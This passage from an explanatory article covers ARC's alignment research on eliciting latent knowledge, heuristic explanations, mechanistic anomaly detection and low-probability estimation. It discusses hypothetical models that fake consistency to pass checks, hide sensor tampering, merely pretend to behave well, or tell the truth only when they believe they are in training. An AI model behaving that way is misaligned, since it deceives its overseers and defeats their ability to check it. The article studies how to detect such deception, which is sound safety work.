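The owner therefore has to trust that at least one reporter will notice the problem. The method also fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another, because an alarm would then be weak evidence about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues think a combination of such measures could work in practice for simple cases of translation, but would almost certainly break down for large models that carry out their own learned optimisation.

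### Asking why the answers fit together

A human simulator and a direct translator can give equally consistent answers for different reasons. When people expect a diamond to stay where it is, a good predictor probably contains some structure that makes its forecasts match that expectation, and the translator's answers are consistent because they reveal this structure. The simulator is consistent because it generates answers that fit what people expect. Christiano and colleagues hoped that methods for tracing these reasons could distinguish the two, and in 2021 this was probably the approach that excited them most.

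A reason, in this sense, is a way to verify that a pattern holds. Suppose the answers show that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes is usually still there after 11. The crudest way to verify this is to run the whole system on many inputs. There is a much shorter way if one neuron represents the diamond's presence at 10 minutes, another represents its presence at 11, and a strong connection links them.

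Training could then select a reporter together with a reason for its consistency. It could favour simple reasons, which would count against the simulator, because its reason has to explain first the pattern in the footage and then how human inference recovers that pattern. It could also favour reasons that depend on facts about the predictor rather than the reporter, although nobody has defined this distinction.

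A more principled version treats consistency as evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and the person are reasoning about the same reality and that the reporter has matched up the right parts of their models. Let *e* be the reason found for the reporter's consistency. In odds form, the evidence for H depends on the ratio

P(*e* | H) / P(*e* | a random reporter).

If H starts at odds of one in a million, it becomes more likely than not only with evidence that is over a million times as likely when H is true as when H is false. A consistent human simulator produces no such evidence, because it would find a consistent story whether or not H was true.

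This approach might catch the reporter that fakes its correlations. A full explanation of why its answers are consistent would have to include its calculations about what the check will penalise. The owner could then reject the reporter without knowing the true answer. But this only works if someone can find the explanation and tell what kind it is, and Christiano and colleagues admitted they had no good account of what reasons are.

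### What became of the search for reasons

ARC developed the idea into research on heuristic explanations, which are arguments about how a computation behaves that make reasonable assumptions where a proof isn't feasible. In an interview (Filan, 2023), Mark Xu, one of the 2021 report's three authors, connects this work to mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual processes inside a network as a possible warning of dangerous behaviour.

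Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault example and proposes a way to distinguish forecasts in which the diamond stays from forecasts in which tampering makes it appear to stay. People would first explain why the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in trusted episodes, then check whether the same explanation accounts for a new forecast. The explanation should fail if the image now comes from a photograph over the lens. This method doesn't require training a reporter to put the predictor's knowledge into words.

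The method works only if the trusted episodes are safe, and an anomaly shows only that an episode differs from them. Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested many detectors on language models that researchers had given odd behaviours, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that the techniques may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better evaluation. These detectors do not use the full explanations that ARC wants, so the result is weak evidence about ARC's plan.

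A former ARC researcher raised a more basic objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025). Some patterns have no deeper explanation, such as a language model predicting "Obama" after "Barack" because the names appear together in its data. An explanation of the model has to include such patterns as plain facts. But it might equally include "the model behaves well whenever people ask it to" as a plain fact, and the good behavior would then need no further explanation, even if the model were only pretending.

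During 2025, ARC reorganised its work around a more concrete goal, which Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* (2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. People can estimate how often a network does something by running it on many random inputs and counting. But if a catastrophic action occurs on one input in a billion, 10,000 runs have only about one chance in 100,000 of including it. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents ARC's matching sampling principle, the conjecture that a method using the network's internal structure can estimate any such quantity at least as well as sampling can.

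The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has evidence for this in a simple case. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method for estimating the average output of a basic kind of neural network with random weights, without running the network. For wide networks, the estimates were more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. ARC compares this result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would extend it through training, when a network acquires anything resembling knowledge of a diamond.

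Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and his replies to the objections in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* set out a bolder position. ARC now expects to explain everything about a purely computational system, including facts it would once have accepted without explanation, such as the value of a queen in chess. Only facts about the outside data would go unexplained, and the method would favor simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack." The claim "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should look for something simpler to derive it from.

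He describes a family of estimators, G_m(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is an explanation and m is the amount of computation allowed. For a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find a single π of roughly the same size that helps answer typical questions about the network.

An explanation that large would be no easier to read than the predictor. People could still test it by comparing its estimates with the results of actual runs, and the test doesn't reward it for agreeing with a deceived observer. But they can do this only where sampling works. For very rare events or new situations, they would have to trust the method that found the explanation to remain accurate.

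In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which must be true for training to produce both. He gives this less than even odds. If both assumptions are correct, people could predict, for example, that a model's accuracy will fall because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also thinks there is a significant chance that, if the plan fails, ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

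Even success would not settle what happens when the vault's AI builds another AI to do its job. Christiano accepts in his 2026 replies that the first AI may be as uncertain about the second as people are about the first. ARC hopes to give the first AI good techniques for this problem but does not promise that the AI will solve it.
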